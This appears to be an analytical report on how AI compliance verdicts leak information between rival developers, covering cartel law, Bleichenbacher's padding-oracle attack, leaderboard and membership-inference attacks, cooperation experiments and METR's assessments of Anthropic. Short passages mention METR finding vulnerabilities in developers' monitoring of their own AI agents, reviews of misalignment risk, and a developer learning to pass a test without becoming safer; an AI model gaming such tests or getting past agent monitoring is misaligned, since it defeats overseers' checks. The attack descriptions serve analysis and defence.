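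The commitment itself may be a bigger legal problem than the report. Competitors that agree not to build models above some level are restricting what they produce, and an antitrust court could object to that even if the attestor disclosed very little. To remove this risk, developers would need legislation or explicit government approval, which Amodei's essay asks for. Conduct commitments carry less of this risk, although a safety standard that happened to keep smaller companies out of the market could also be challenged.

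An attestor could itself be liable for its part in an unlawful agreement, at least in Europe. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 for its part in the peroxides cartel, because it had not penalised a consultancy in this way before. AC-Treuhand appealed, arguing that it was not a party to the agreement. The court dismissed the appeal and held that a firm can be liable for a cartel even if it isn't active in the market concerned, according to the Court of First Instance's *A consultancy firm which has contributed to the implementation of a cartel* (2008). The EU's highest court later upheld the same principle in a case about heat stabilisers, as PYMNTS's *Brussels court of justice rules against cartel facilitators* reports. In that case, AC-Treuhand had collected and supplied sales data and monitored the agreements. An attestor that monitored an unlawful agreement between AI developers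 would be doing similar work.

The developers also could not defend themselves by pointing out how little they had shared. Research by Sugaya and Wolitzky shows that a cartel may hold together better when its members know less about one another. Wolitzky told MIT News that companies under investigation for price-fixing have used this defense because of the common belief that colluding firms share a lot of information.

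## Experiments on yes-or-no answers and on cooperation

Computer scientists have reconstructed secrets from yes-or-no answers alone, and economists have paid students to play repeated games under different kinds of report. Neither group used compliance verdicts, but their experiments test the earlier claims that a series of passes and fails can reveal a secret and that the form of a report affects cooperation.

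### Decrypting a message with error replies

Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed how to decrypt an RSA-encrypted message using only a server's error messages about formatting. With RSA, anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Under the standard then in use, every message began with the same two bytes, followed by random padding, a zero byte and the data. The server returned an error if a decrypted message had the wrong format. An attacker who had intercepted someone else's message could send the server altered copies and learn one bit from each reply.

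The attack exploits a feature of RSA. Without knowing the hidden message m, an attacker can turn its encrypted form into the encrypted form of m × s, for any number s. (The product wraps round at a large number that is part of the public key.) The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker tries values of s until the server accepts one. Acceptance means that m × s starts with the two standard bytes, so it lies in a narrow, known range.
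2. Only some values of m are consistent with that. The attacker keeps those and discards the rest.
3. Once the remaining values form a single range, the attacker picks each new s so that an acceptance cuts the range roughly in half, and continues until one value is left.

The attacker spends almost all the queries on getting the first few acceptances. Under Bleichenbacher's cautious assumptions, the server accepts about one early attempt in 364,000. In the halving stage it accepts about one in 11, because the attacker already knows enough to choose queries well. He expected to need about a million queries for a 1,024-bit key, and his tests on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million. For a key one bit longer than a multiple of eight, about 8,000 queries would have been enough.

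Measured the same way as a verdict, an early rejection carries about 0.000004 bits of information and an early acceptance about 18, because early acceptances are much rarer. A fail at a limit that almost nobody breaks is informative for the same reason.

Bleichenbacher also reported a check of three real servers. One verified only the format. Another checked more but returned different error messages for different faults, so the attack still worked. Only the third rejected every faulty message in the same way. Even identical error messages can leak information if their timing differs. If a server verifies a signature only when the format is right, it takes longer to reject a well-formatted message, and the attacker can measure the delay.

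An attestor could make both mistakes. If it words a failure for missing filters differently from one for poor record-keeping, Birch can tell why Alder failed. If Alder's audit stops at the first serious breach but otherwise runs for months, Birch can infer the result from how soon it ends. Standard wording and a fixed publication date prevent both leaks.

### Leaderboards and training data

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, scores contestants' predictions against hidden answers. One common score, log-loss, penalises a contestant for giving the true answer a low probability. If a contestant assigns a different probability to each item in a small batch, each possible combination of true answers produces a different score, so the contestant can work out the answers from the score.

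In the first stage of a cancer-screening contest, Whitehill (2017) inferred the hidden test answers from the scores his submissions received, as described in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*. He achieved a perfect log-loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth of 848 contestants without training a model to do the task. Because each score was a long decimal, each submission revealed several answers at once. Whitehill also devised an attack for contests that report only accuracy, measured on a fixed but unknown part of the test.

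Organisers had tried to prevent such attacks by rounding scores and limiting how often contestants could submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard with a mathematical guarantee. It shows a new score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old one. It withstood practical attacks and remained useful on real submissions from a Kaggle contest. Most submissions produce no new information, much as passes add nothing to the privacy loss under AboveThreshold.

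In these contests, the party being tested is the attacker, and the test is the secret. A developer like Alder could attack an attestor in the same way. If it can submit successive versions of a model and see each result, it may learn to pass the test without making the model any safer. Whitehill's remedy was to judge contestants only on data not used for earlier scores. An attestor could likewise use one set of tests for Alder's practice runs and another for the official verdict.

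Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Early versions used the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. In 2021 Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attack could work from the answers alone. According to *AdaMixup* (2025), their attack makes many small changes to a record and counts how often the model still gives the same label. The label tends to change less often for records the model was trained on.

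Label-only attacks worked much less well when researchers first tried them on large language models. In one comparison in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), three earlier label-only attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.55 in 12 of 16 settings, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and between 0.68 and 0.73 in the other four. Attacks that used the model's probabilities scored as high as 0.83. The paper's own method, PETAL, tries to estimate those probabilities from how close in meaning the model's words are to those of the real text.

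Researchers have since extended these attacks to other targets. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduced the first such attack on models that classify whole graphs. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) uses only a language model's generated text to infer whether its training data covered a given entity, instead of testing one passage at a time. Removing the probabilities therefore weakened many attacks but did not rule them out.

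### How far the attacks carry over to compliance

All these attackers choose their own questions and can ask each one with almost no effort. Birch, however, sees only a few verdicts a year, on limits that the agreement has set. Even at one verdict a month, it would need more than 80,000 years to collect a million.

However, Birch is also trying to learn a much smaller secret. Bleichenbacher's attack recovers about 1,000 bits and needs about 1,000 queries for each, because most of the answers are almost certain in advance. Alder's level is only four bits, and a single verdict at the median limit reveals one of them. The small number of verdicts therefore protects Alder less than the comparison with a million queries suggests.

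The comparison is closer if the agreement lets any signatory that suspects a breach ask the attestor to investigate and receive the answer. Birch could then choose its own questions, as in the four-question search. The attestor could reduce this risk by limiting the number of complaints or, as with triggered checks, by holding the results until its next regular report.

### Cooperation when signals are sometimes wrong

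In a typical laboratory game, a computer pairs students anonymously to play the prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor. When the game ends, the students play again with new partners so they can learn from experience.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran such a game with 206 people at New York University and a 90% chance of continuing. They kept the expected payoffs the same and changed only what players saw. Some players saw their partner's actual choice, while others saw a signal of it that was wrong 10% of the time. The signals were either public, so both players saw both, or private, so each player saw only the signal about the other. The table gives cooperation rates in the last four games of each session.

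| What players saw | Participants | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's actual choice | 66 | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy signals, public | 68 | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy signal, private | 72 | 61% | 46% |

In theory, noisy signals should reduce cooperation. If one bad public signal ended cooperation for good, false alarms would leave two compliant players with only 37% of the gains from full cooperation. Cooperation should be harder still with private signals, because neither player knows what the other has seen, and any cooperative equilibrium requires players to randomise in complicated ways.

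The students cooperated at least as much with noise as without it, largely by being lenient, that is, by overlooking an isolated bad signal. In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy softened the effect of noise on efficiency. The students also reacted more strongly to accurate information than to noisy information, whereas the simplest equilibrium that works with private signals predicts the opposite.

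An attestor that publishes every verdict to all signatories creates public signals, while one that reports on Alder only to Birch creates private ones. The results slightly favour publishing to everyone, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first round. The evidence from larger groups is stronger. Aoyagi and colleagues reproduce results from Duffy and Ochs (2009), whose players met a different member of their group each round and didn't see what happened in other pairs. Players in groups of 6 and 14 couldn't sustain cooperation, even though it was theoretically possible. Six developers that each know only their own dealings with the others might have the same trouble.

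### Leniency and forgiveness

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, added errors to the actions themselves. Their 384 participants at Harvard played games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. The computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, and the partner saw only the reversed move. When the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, players cooperated 78% of the time with no errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16, and 59% with an error rate of 1/8.

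The size of the benefit mattered too. At the higher error rate, players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time in the three versions of the game where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 32% in the one where it couldn't. This broadly fits the theory, but the theory predicts no cooperation in that last version, and many players always defected where cooperating would have earned them more. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016.

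With an error rate of 1/8, two players who always mean to cooperate have an 88% chance of at least one accidental defection in eight rounds. Players allowed for such accidents. In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they still cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds just after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. Many also returned to cooperation after punishing. One of the most common cooperative strategies was to retaliate only after two defections in a row, which resembles an attestor's rule of waiting for a second alarm before announcing a fail.

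Developers might therefore tolerate a few false alarms better than the earlier calculations imply, because those assumed that a single fail ends cooperation. The drop at 1/8 suggests that this tolerance has a limit. An attestor's false alarm does no harm in itself, so it might be easier to forgive than a reversed choice, which cost the partner money.

The experiment in *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Frechette and Stacchetti, 2016) comes closest to a published pass or fail. In its partnership game, the outcome depends partly on chance, and both players see a signal with two possible values. Aoyagi and colleagues report that these players were also more lenient and forgiving than players who observe each other perfectly. Embrey and colleagues let players exchange structured messages at the start of each period to study renegotiation, in which players agree to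 skip a costly punishment like the price wars in Green and Porter's model. Signatories that meet regularly could likewise talk each other out of responding to a fail.

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) tested a public signal on a continuous scale. Payoffs fell as the noise increased, but they were below the theoretical maximum when noise was low and above it when noise was high. The strategies that best fitted the players' behaviour switched between cooperation and punishment when the signal crossed a cutoff. Players set the cutoff lower in noisier games, so it took a worse signal to make them stop cooperating. In effect, they turned a graded report into a binary one and adjusted the cutoff themselves. This supports the earlier argument that an attestor can publish only a verdict without losing much deterrence, provided it chooses the right cutoff.

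Adding punishment doesn't necessarily help when signals are sometimes wrong. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011), players contributed to a common fund and could pay to reduce each other's earnings. When players could see contributions exactly, harsher punishments raised both contributions and net earnings. When the information was sometimes wrong, the ordinary punishment option made players significantly worse off, even in the long run.

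### Less frequent decisions and delayed reports

The theory of delayed reports predicts that waiting for several signals can make cooperation easier. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested a related prediction with 288 students at Tilburg University. Two sellers each choose to produce 3 or 4 units, and they see the market price but not each other's output. One extra unit lowers the expected price by 1, which is easy to miss because random shocks typically move the price by 1.3.

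Each choice lasted one, two or three periods, depending on the treatment. Under the experiment's parameters, collusion can be an equilibrium only with two. With one period, sellers must react to a single noisy price, so they often punish each other by mistake. With three, a seller who cheats profits for too long before the other can respond. Half the students could chat for two minutes before each game.

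| Periods each choice lasts | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Average length of initial cooperation with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 70% | 2.9 periods |
| 2 | 24% | 74% | 5.9 periods |
| 3 | 23% | 66% | 3.1 periods |

Without chat, the predicted peak at two periods doesn't appear. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012), an earlier version of the study, found signs of a peak in the last two of seven games, but it had only 96 students and the pattern disappeared in the larger sample. With chat, the peak appears mainly in how long pairs cooperated before the first defection. After adjusting for game length, overall cooperation was also 11 to 13 percentage points higher with two periods than with one or three.

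Chat made far more difference, nearly tripling cooperation. The students also seemed to understand the problem each treatment posed. When they had to react to single prices, 18.5% of pairs discussed overlooking a bad price, compared with 4.8% when choices lasted three periods. AI developers can talk to one another, so the results with chat are the better guide.

This experiment changed both how often players could act and how many signals they received at once, whereas delaying a report changes only when the information arrives. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, tested that change alone with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. In their main treatments, a period lasted 0.15 seconds, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. A public signal rose with probability 3/4 in periods when both cooperated and 1/2 otherwise. Some players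 watched the signal move in real time, while others saw it only at the end of each block of 100 periods.

The delayed signal was informative enough to detect steady cheating. A pair that cooperated throughout a block could expect 75 rises, and a pair that never jointly cooperated could expect 50, so a cutoff halfway between would misjudge fewer than one block in 100. In theory, full cooperation earns a pair 30 points a period. The best equilibrium of the usual kind yields at most 20 without delay, while players can reach more than 29 with delay.

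Delay instead reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, from a starting rate of 56%, and lowered earnings. Letting players announce their planned strategies raised cooperation by about 11 points. A pilot with 66 students and different payoffs had also found that delay did harm.

Much of the effect came from how games began. After Evdokimov and Rahman accounted for each pair's opening choices, delay no longer had a significant effect on mutual cooperation. Players who knew they would get no news for a while were probably warier of cooperating first. Those who saw the signal in real time could still ignore brief dips and wait for a trend, so they may already have had much of the benefit of pooling.

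This is a reason for Alder and Birch to be cautious about the yearly reports that looked best at a discount factor of 0.95. Pooling results can still make an attestor's verdict more accurate, but a long wait for the first verdict might keep an agreement from getting started. The attestor could report often at first and less often once each side had some evidence that the other was complying, though this would leak more information in the early months.

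### What students can show about firms

The students in these games earned an average of between about $20 and $35 for a session of about an hour and a half. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, they took an average of 1.3 seconds over each decision. A developer deciding whether to break an agreement would have billions of dollars at stake and months to consult lawyers and engineers. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often developers would cooperate. The comparisons between treatments are more useful, because if an effect doesn't appear under conditions designed to produce it, an agreement probably shouldn't depend on it.

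The games also differ from an AI race in ways that more money wouldn't fix. Students start again with a new partner after each game, while developers may get only one attempt. Researchers usually analyse the later games, when players have learned, but players' first attempts might be a better guide to how developers would act. In Evdokimov and Rahman's unpaid practice games, delay had no significant effect. Students also can't win so decisively in one round that the others never get to respond, as a developer might.

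Records of real cartels offer a partial check on the experiments. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) note that the conditions that favour collusion in theory, such as having few firms, only weakly predict where investigators find cartels. Those studies cover only cartels that were caught. The laboratory results on delay, however, do fit a historical example. Evdokimov and Rahman note that the Joint Executive Committee, which controlled much of American rail freight in the late nineteenth century, published statistics every week so that members could check on one another.

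None of these experiments compared binary, graded and delayed reports within the same game. Embrey and colleagues used a two-valued signal and Aoyagi and Fréchette a continuous one, but their games also differed in payoffs and rules, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the report. Cason and Khan (1999), in *A laboratory study of voluntary public goods provision with imperfect monitoring*, revealed contributions only every six periods, but the information was exact, so there were no errors for the delay to average out. Newer projects address related questions. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) study public signals whose errors are correlated, as they would be if an attestor misunderstood two developers in the same way. Erkal, Koh and Lam (2022), in *Time-Based and Milestone-Based Feedback in Public Goods Provision (In-Person Laboratory Experiments)*, registered a plan to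 compare feedback at set times with feedback at milestones, which is much like comparing calendar checks with triggered checks.

The games also do not model leakage. Players know the payoffs from the start, and a report shows only what a partner did or probably did, so they cannot use it to choose a more profitable time to defect.

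## Published assessments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outside evaluators have begun to study confidential data at the leading AI developers and publish their conclusions. They have written about risk and the pace of research, but haven't yet judged whether a developer kept a promise to a rival. Their reports are written for the public, but competitors can read them too. Because the developers have a say in what is published, the reports give some idea of which facts a developer will release and which it insists on withholding.

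### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed published assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR asked whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it involved about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

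METR had access to detailed information about Anthropic's models. Its list of that information, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power Anthropic spent on each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a model that didn't exist yet. But METR worked only from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

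Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because the index understated Anthropic's older models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training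 compute as the explanation.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table and notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

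The public therefore has the overall estimate, the benchmark trend with its uncertainty, METR's guess at AI's share, and some remarks from Anthropic's staff. It also has the finding that no shortage of computing power or data was holding Anthropic back. It doesn't have the analysis behind that finding, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted. Chan and Huamani add that the redactions limited METR's ability to share more detailed estimates of acceleration.

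Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The pattern of redactions suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals would gain much more from its methods than from its pace. But Anthropic may have had another reason to reveal its pace, since it was about to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome a headline about faster progress.

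The right to flag a redaction protects readers from a report that a company has quietly trimmed, but it can also help a rival. If Alder redacts only valuable passages, each flagged gap shows Birch where they are. The remedy is the same as for a developer that declines to confirm or deny. An agreement could list the categories that every report leaves out, such as training methods and compute, so that a gap in Alder's report would look like a gap in anyone else's.

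An attestor can also judge the redactions. In March, METR (2026) read the full text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the public reasons for them. Such a judgment reassures the reader while revealing almost nothing about capability. In November, METR was more reserved, recording Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa.

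### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes close to giving a real threshold verdict. The company thinks that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously improve themselves, may start to become an issue at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" (quoted in SiliconANGLE). The public version of the report put Anthropic below that threshold, with less confidence than before. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

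METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

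The 1.97 and the private estimate rest on the account of Brinsa, a commentator, but METR's own words support the direction of his account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

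A developer would publish the same sentence with an estimate of 1.97 as with one of 1.3, so a reader of the public version couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2. If the August estimate was about as uncertain as METR's benchmark trend, a developer with an estimate of 1.97 would have a 46% chance of really being above 2, while one with an estimate of 1.3 would have a chance of less than 1%.

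A third grade, "too close to call," would fix this for a regulator but would also reveal a great deal to a rival. In the example with 16 levels, suppose the attestor reports a pass for levels 1 to 7, "too close to call" for 8 and 9, and a fail for 10 to 16. A pass or a fail carries 1.2 bits. The middle grade, which goes to the developers nearest the limit, carries 3 bits because it leaves Birch with only two possible levels.

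The verdict also depended on what counts towards a doubling. METR's headline figure compares the recent pace with that of an earlier period, whatever caused the change. Anthropic's public statement, as Benzinga summarises it, concerns only AI's contribution. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic would then be below a doubling if only AI's contribution counts, but at a doubling by METR's measure. AI may also have been helping already during METR's baseline period, in which case the true speed-up over research without AI would be higher. If two signatories promised to stay "below a doubling" without settling these points, each could be sure that the other had cheated.

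### What "about twice as fast" tells a rival

Suppose Birch had considered every acceleration factor from 1 to 3 equally likely. An error-free verdict of "below 2" would halve that range, giving Birch 1 bit of information. METR's estimate of 1.9 gives Birch only about 0.6 bits, because its confidence interval covers about two-thirds of the range. Because of measurement error, the estimate revealed less about Anthropic than an error-free verdict would have, even though 1.9 looks far more precise.

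How much people learned from METR's report depended on what they already believed. An Anthropic system card, the document the company publishes alongside a model, had already given an estimated speedup of about 1.7 times, and Mowshowitz writes that the report changed his view only slightly. It startled others, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed things up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A rival developer would probably react more like Mowshowitz, because it can see how much its AI speeds up its own staff.

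The report gives rivals information they couldn't get by testing Anthropic's products. A chart in Mowshowitz's post shows the company's internal models beside its public ones. The internal models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump and otherwise kept to its old pace, though he notes that one could argue this from the public models alone. METR dated the internal models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so a rival can compare the company's launches with its actual progress.

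A growth rate also becomes more useful to a rival over time. Suppose Alder's best internal model is six months ahead of its released one, and Alder used to gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Birch would have estimated the internal model's score by adding 7 points to the released model's. If Alder's pace has doubled, Birch should add 14 points instead, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would make that 9 to 21. Birch also needs the growth rate to bring a delayed verdict up to date, and a report like METR's provides it.

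METR's finding about the July models came out 16 weeks after the date it describes. If Anthropic were progressing twice as fast, it would have made about 32 weeks' worth of progress at its old pace by then. The same delay would therefore leave a rival, and any regulator who had to rely on the published report, much further out of date.

The explanations may be more useful to a rival than the numbers. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, credited AI with most of the gain and saw no bottleneck ahead. This suggests that another developer could speed up the same way without waiting for more chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now use AI to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Neither remark would surprise anyone who runs an AI laboratory, which may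 be why Anthropic let METR publish them. Even so, learning that a doubling is possible could encourage a competitor, as rumours of a breakthrough encouraged OpenAI to work on Navier–Stokes.

### Access and disclosure at the three developers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) sets out the company's standing terms for evaluators. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower publication rights. The company explained that some of its information would help malicious actors and some, such as details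 of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

The word "narrow" is hard to reconcile with the November assessment, in which Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the best evidence. But that work began two months before the announcement, so it may have been under different terms. METR's next few reports should show whether the new terms make much difference.

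Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that he also supported the idea of independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Chan and Huamani.

METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week tests this year of developers' systems for monitoring their own AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. METR carried out the second jointly with someone from Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Such findings tell a competitor little about how capable a model is, but they would interest anyone hoping to get past the monitoring, so METR's own security matters to both companies. The page also describes two security incidents at METR this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

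Google DeepMind publishes a binary result about itself. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon marks both of the company's thresholds for AI research as "not reached," according to FutureSearch, a forecasting group. FutureSearch judges that the company is well short of both and gives about a 31% chance that it will report a crossing before the end of 2027. Forecasters, including a rival's, can thus combine a bare "not reached" with other information to estimate when that result might change.

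### Grading the evidence instead of the developer

METR's review of 20 October covered another part of Anthropic's August report, on whether misaligned models could do serious harm in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the catastrophic risk low as of July, but it described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar judgment on the February risk report, agreeing that the risk from automated research was very low but finding the evidence presented inadequate.

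These reports grade the conclusion and the evidence separately. A binary report would have recorded a pass both times, without showing that the argument was weak. The evidence grade also leaks little about a developer's capabilities, because a developer at any level of capability can write a poor safety argument.

METR's reasons reveal more than its two grades. In October METR explained that it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. A rival could infer that people with inside access thought Anthropic's July models still had important weaknesses. METR also disclosed that examples withheld from the public had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That disclosure helps a regulator, but it might also help an intruder. An attestor could publish the two grades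 and send the reasons only to the developer's board and the regulator.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels as a standard scale for how much confidence an audit deserves, whatever it concludes. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-1, the best practice when they wrote in January, is their baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the two highest levels is feasible yet.

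METR's acceleration study is hard to place on this scale. Its access to internal data looks like AAL-2, but METR relied on the company's records and needed the company to agree to each request.

Printing an assurance level beside a verdict would change what Birch learns. A higher level implies fewer false alarms, so Birch would learn more from a fail. The level itself could also leak information. If only the most advanced developers need AAL-2, Birch could infer from Alder's move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 that Alder has become one of them. This could matter a lot for a company that has caught up in secret, but it hardly matters for one that everyone already knows is among the most advanced.

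Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. People would then no longer take an old pass as reassurance about a new model. But if Alder's pass lapses on a Tuesday in May, Birch knows that something important changed at Alder around then. As with triggered checks, the attestor could delay the public update until a fixed date, but this would leave customers with an outdated pass for a few weeks.

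### Relying on the evaluator's word

Redaction makes readers trust the evaluator instead of the developer. Brinsa quotes METR's acknowledgment that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal." Birch would face the same problem. Suppose Birch thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Alder is cheating. A pass from an attestor that always catches cheats, and that Birch fully trusts, removes the suspicion. If Birch instead thinks there is an even chance that the attestor would pass Alder whatever it found, a pass only lowers the suspicion to one in nine. The less evidence an attestor can publish, the more the agreement depends on the attestor's independence.

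Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks that independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

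Since he wrote in September, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic on how fast the company was accelerating, which has some value. In August it also announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, which should help with staffing. The point about authority still holds, because Anthropic grants METR access voluntarily.

In late November, the British House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. She wrote that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,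 had conceded the same point in November and argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day under the same title. He accepted the case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

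Byrne has the stronger argument about the reason Anthropic gave, because a confidential copy wouldn't go to other developers. A company could still object that each new reader makes a leak more likely, but that risk justifies strict handling, such as letting members read the report in a locked room, rather than showing them nothing. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect auditors to publish redacted versions while boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full text.

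### What readers did with the findings

The reactions on record come from commentators, forecasters and politicians. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might nearly fully automate it by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's official review and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz, who quotes both, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

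Outsiders also infer a good deal from figures that companies publish themselves. METR's Thomas Kwa used a figure Anthropic published about the second quarter of 2026 to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's researchers. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Given that disagreement, a rival may well draw the wrong conclusion from the same figure.

None of this shows that a competitor changed its plans. Anthropic's redactions are good evidence that it expects competitors to use what they read, but not that any have done so. A competitor that moved researchers or brought a training run forward in November would have had no reason to announce it, and the resulting model might not appear for months. By then it would be hard to separate the effect of METR's report from that of everything else the company had learned, including from its own experiments. Ding had the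 same problem when trying to trace OpenAI's reaction to Anthropic's April warning.

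## AI rules and announcements that reveal thresholds and dates

METR and Anthropic decided case by case what the public could read. Laws and standing company policies determine much of this in advance by setting the threshold that triggers a report, its due date and who receives it. The US government, the EU and California all have such rules, and AI companies have been announcing their own threshold results since 2025.

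### The US review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creating a government review of the most capable AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom it chooses together with the government. Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

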